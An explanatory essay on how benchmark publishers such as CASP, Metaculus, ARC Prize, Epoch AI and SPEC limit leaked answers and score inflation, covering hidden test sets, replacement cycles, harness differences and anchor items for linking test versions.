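A benchmark can guard against leaked answers by using questions whose answers are not yet known or published. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions of protein shapes this way every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give the organisers its sequence of amino acids. Teams submit predicted shapes before the laboratories publish theirs, and independent assessors compare the two. Memorised answers therefore could not explain why Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outscored its rivals in 2020.

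Forecasting contests apply the same idea to world events. Metaculus' *FutureEval* runs a tournament every four months in which developers' bots answer questions about science, technology, health and politics. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

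The summer result is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is also consistent with a true lead of 5 points for either side. The bots have improved by much more than that since 2025. But a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, and if Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results in the same season, luck will have slightly inflated their score.

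Bots can still find shortcuts. ForecastBench, a similar test, shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it, so a bot that repeated the price would have beaten most of them. This affects how to interpret the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, because a model could get close to the best human forecasters partly by relying on the market.

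This kind of test suits questions that someone will soon answer anyway and whose answers are easy to check, such as the shape of a protein, the result of an experiment or the outcome of an election. It doesn't suit the quality of an essay or the tact of medical advice, because no later event settles them. It is also slow enough that a company can release several models during a four-month tournament. Blind tests protect against leaked answers but not against priority shift, because entrants can still neglect whatever the contest leaves out.

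### Who holds the hidden test?

For most other qualities, a publisher has to write questions with known answers and keep them secret. ARC-AGI is a series of tests made of puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that publishes the tests, divides the tasks into three groups:

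- **Public** tasks are open to everyone for practice and research.
- **Semi-private** tasks are for testing commercial models. ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers, so it requires agreements that the companies will not keep the data.
- **Private** tasks decide the prize competition on Kaggle, and only a few trusted people have access to them.

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but says donors get no access to semi-private or private tasks. It admits that the semi-private tasks may leak over time, and checks for this by comparing scores on them with scores on the public tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have become as familiar as the public ones. But the gap also narrows as both scores approach 100 percent, and it varies by chance. Each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has 120 tasks. If a system solves half of them and its successes are independent,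 its scores on two equally hard sets would typically differ by about 6 points. ARC Prize wants the two scores to be within 3 points of each other before it verifies an outside entry.

OpenAI paid for 300 problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and received the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it kept to this. The held-out set helps detect only large inflation in scores. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, luck typically moves its score on 50 of them by about 6 percentage points.

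When a test is secret, readers have to trust whoever holds it. With ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks, readers have to trust companies to delete the tasks they receive. With FrontierMath, they had to trust a company that already had most of the answers. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find, because only the publisher and its chosen reviewers can check a private test, while anyone can check the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

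The private tasks are safer because entrants hand over their systems, which run offline. But companies that keep their models' weights secret won't enter on those terms, so the most secure test leaves out most of the leading models.

Scores can leak information about private tasks. A contestant could write a program that leaves one task blank and see whether the score falls. After 100 such submissions, each omitting a different task, and one complete submission, the contestant would know which of 100 tasks the program had solved. By 2024 ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and had acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Different teams received those scores, so no one team could have used them all. For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed scores on semi-private tasks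 while the contest ran and used the private tasks only once, after it closed.

Hiding a test's questions also doesn't hide their style, as with AILuminate's hidden prompts. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning team, which scored 24 percent on the private tasks, relied heavily on synthetic data, in effect machine-made practice material. A system trained this way has learned a real skill, solving unfamiliar ARC puzzles, but it may do no better on other kinds of unfamiliar problems. Whether part of the gain is inflation therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

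### SPEC's replacement cycle

SPEC replaces its programs rather than hiding them. Its processor suites date from 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. In *Fading Into The Sunset*, Reilly (1996) explained why SPEC was retiring its 1992 suite. Some of its programs finished in under five seconds on fast machines, so small timing errors noticeably affected the results. Real applications had also become larger. Finally, SPEC wanted "a moving target", so that optimisations for particular tests would be less effective.

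SPEC kept its 2006 CPU suite for eleven years, which gave vendors time to push the ratio for one of its programs, libquantum, into the thousands. A compiler team has less reason to spend a year on a trick for one program if it expects that program to be dropped in three years.

SPEC released CPU 2026 on 5 May 2026, after its members had evaluated more than 70 applications and chosen 38. Three months after the release, SPEC began requiring every result submitted for the old suite, CPU 2017, to come with a CPU 2026 result. After six months, it stopped accepting CPU 2017 results. Vendors may still publish them elsewhere if they disclose that SPEC has retired the suite. Without these deadlines, vendors would keep quoting whichever suite made their products look better.

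SPEC offers no formula for converting CPU 2017 scores to CPU 2026 scores. In its trials with early versions of the new suite, machines that scored higher on one suite tended to score higher on the other, but the correlation was "far from perfect".

### Tests that change every few months

AI tests need replacing more often than SPEC's, because companies can retrain a model within months. LiveBench, launched in 2024, takes its questions from recent sources such as mathematics contests, research papers and news articles, and regularly replaces some of the questions. Only scores from the same release are comparable, because a 65 on one release may be as good as a 70 on the previous one if the new questions are harder.

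The publisher can fix this by running old models on the new questions, but that costs money, and companies withdraw old models. Epoch AI had a smaller version of this problem when it changed a rule in a test based on a card game. It reran only three of the older models and warned that the others' scores might not be directly comparable, though it was reasonably confident that the change would not have affected them.

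ARC Prize now aims to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year, whether or not anyone has compromised the old one. This is a clear exception to the prediction that publishers wait for a test to fail before replacing it. But a year may already be too long. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in simple games without telling them the rules or the goal, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows the best score rising from 30.16 percent at the end of July 2026 to 99.95 percent in early September.

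Part of that rise probably comes from a change in how ARC Prize runs the test. Its standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A newer option, the provider adapter, preserves the model's record of its reasoning between moves. The table shows the difference. Its figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the other three models, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the results page.

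| Model | Standard software (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The scores were therefore not comparable, even though the questions stayed secret and unchanged. The choice of software also changes which model ranks first. The test barely separates these models when they use the adapter, but the standard version still separates them. ARC Prize labels the two results and reports them separately.

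### Linking old and new versions

Buyers who want to know which model is best today are better off with a fresh test, but a long series is better for measuring progress over several years. HPL's fixed rules let people compare a supercomputer from 1993 with one from 2026, which they couldn't do with two unrelated tests. If a publisher replaces its questions every six months and makes them harder each time, it might report top scores of 70, 71 and 69 percent while models improve greatly.

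Examination boards compare scores across versions of a test by using anchor items, questions that appear in both the old and the new version. Suppose last year's best model scored 60 percent on the old test, including 60 percent on the anchor items. This year's best scores 70 percent on the anchors and 64 percent on the new questions. Taken at face value, these scores mean that models have improved by 10 points and that the new questions are 6 points harder. But if leaks have inflated this year's anchor score by 6 points, the true improvement is 4 points and the new questions are no harder. Anchors are the oldest questions in the test, so they are the most likely to have leaked.

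Running last year's model on the new questions would separate the two explanations. Neither model has seen those questions, so the difference between their scores is a fair measure of progress. The improvement is 10 points if the old model scores 54 percent, but only 4 if it scores 60. Models with downloadable weights are especially useful because nobody can withdraw or alter the copies that a publisher keeps.

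Running old models on a new test doesn't show how the two scales relate if the new test is too hard for those models. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 and 30.16, so GPT-5.6 led on the first test and Claude Opus 5 on the second. A score near zero on the new test tells us little about how it relates to the old one.

It also doesn't justify a single conversion factor. SPEC's transition period gave vendors a reason to run both suites on the same machines, so others can study how the scores relate. On the three chips ServeTheHome tested, one factor would have converted the single-copy integer scores well, but not the floating-point ones.

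Forecasting tests need a fixed reference point even more, because the questions change completely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive on questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus sets the skill of one old model, GPT-4o, at zero and also compares bots with people. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their underlying score had not changed. The index fell because the reference point used to rescale the scores had risen by 36.9 percent.

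Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, using models that have been scored on several of the same tests. On this index, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores 144.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.6. The index can continue after any one test is retired. But if several of the tests have leaked, the inflated scores also inflate the index, and a reader can't tell from the single number which tests are responsible.
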